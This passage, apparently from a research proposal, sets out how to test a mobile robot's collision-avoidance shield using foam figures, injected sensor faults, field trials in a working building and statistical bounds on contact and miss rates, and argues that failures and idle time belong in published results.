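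Foam figures on remote-controlled bases would stand in for people. Some should move as the shield's game model allows and others faster, because a shield is more useful if it fails gracefully outside its model. Using figures would also let the team repeat the runs with the shield off. Portable cameras on tripods would record the true positions of the robot and the figures, so the team could check every label against them.

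The main unit of evidence would be the room rather than the run, because ten runs in one kitchen share the same floor and windows. If the robot touched nothing in any of the 20 rooms, the upper bound on the share of such rooms where it would touch something would be 14 per cent. Lowering the bound to 5 per cent would take about 60 rooms without contact.

The team would then inject faults one at a time: a wet patch, a dazzling lamp, delayed readings, a blocked section of the lidar, and a false "no person ahead" label when a figure is standing there. Each fault breaks a known assumption by a known amount, so the results would show how far each assumption can fail before the robot makes contact. The false labels would also let the team estimate the chance of contact after a missed detection.

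A second stage, in a working building, would measure the miss rate. The robot would drive slowly, with an attendant at the stop button and a separate sensor system that can also halt it. Reviewers would check the recordings for people the shield's perception had missed. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one encounter in 1,000 ends in a miss, the robot would need 2,995 encounters without a miss. At 100 encounters a day, that would take 30 days, about as long as the longest STRANDS run. The team should replay any misses in the laboratory, because real misses may last longer than the injected ones.

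Published results would have to include the failures. For every contact and near miss, other researchers need the log, the video and a judgement about which assumption failed, along with the number of encounters, metres driven and interventions. Hawes and colleagues partly did this by publishing their failed recoveries and the reasons their 2015 runs ended. Published results should also give the time the robot spent standing still and the tasks it abandoned, since a shield that keeps the robot stationary would otherwise get a perfect score.
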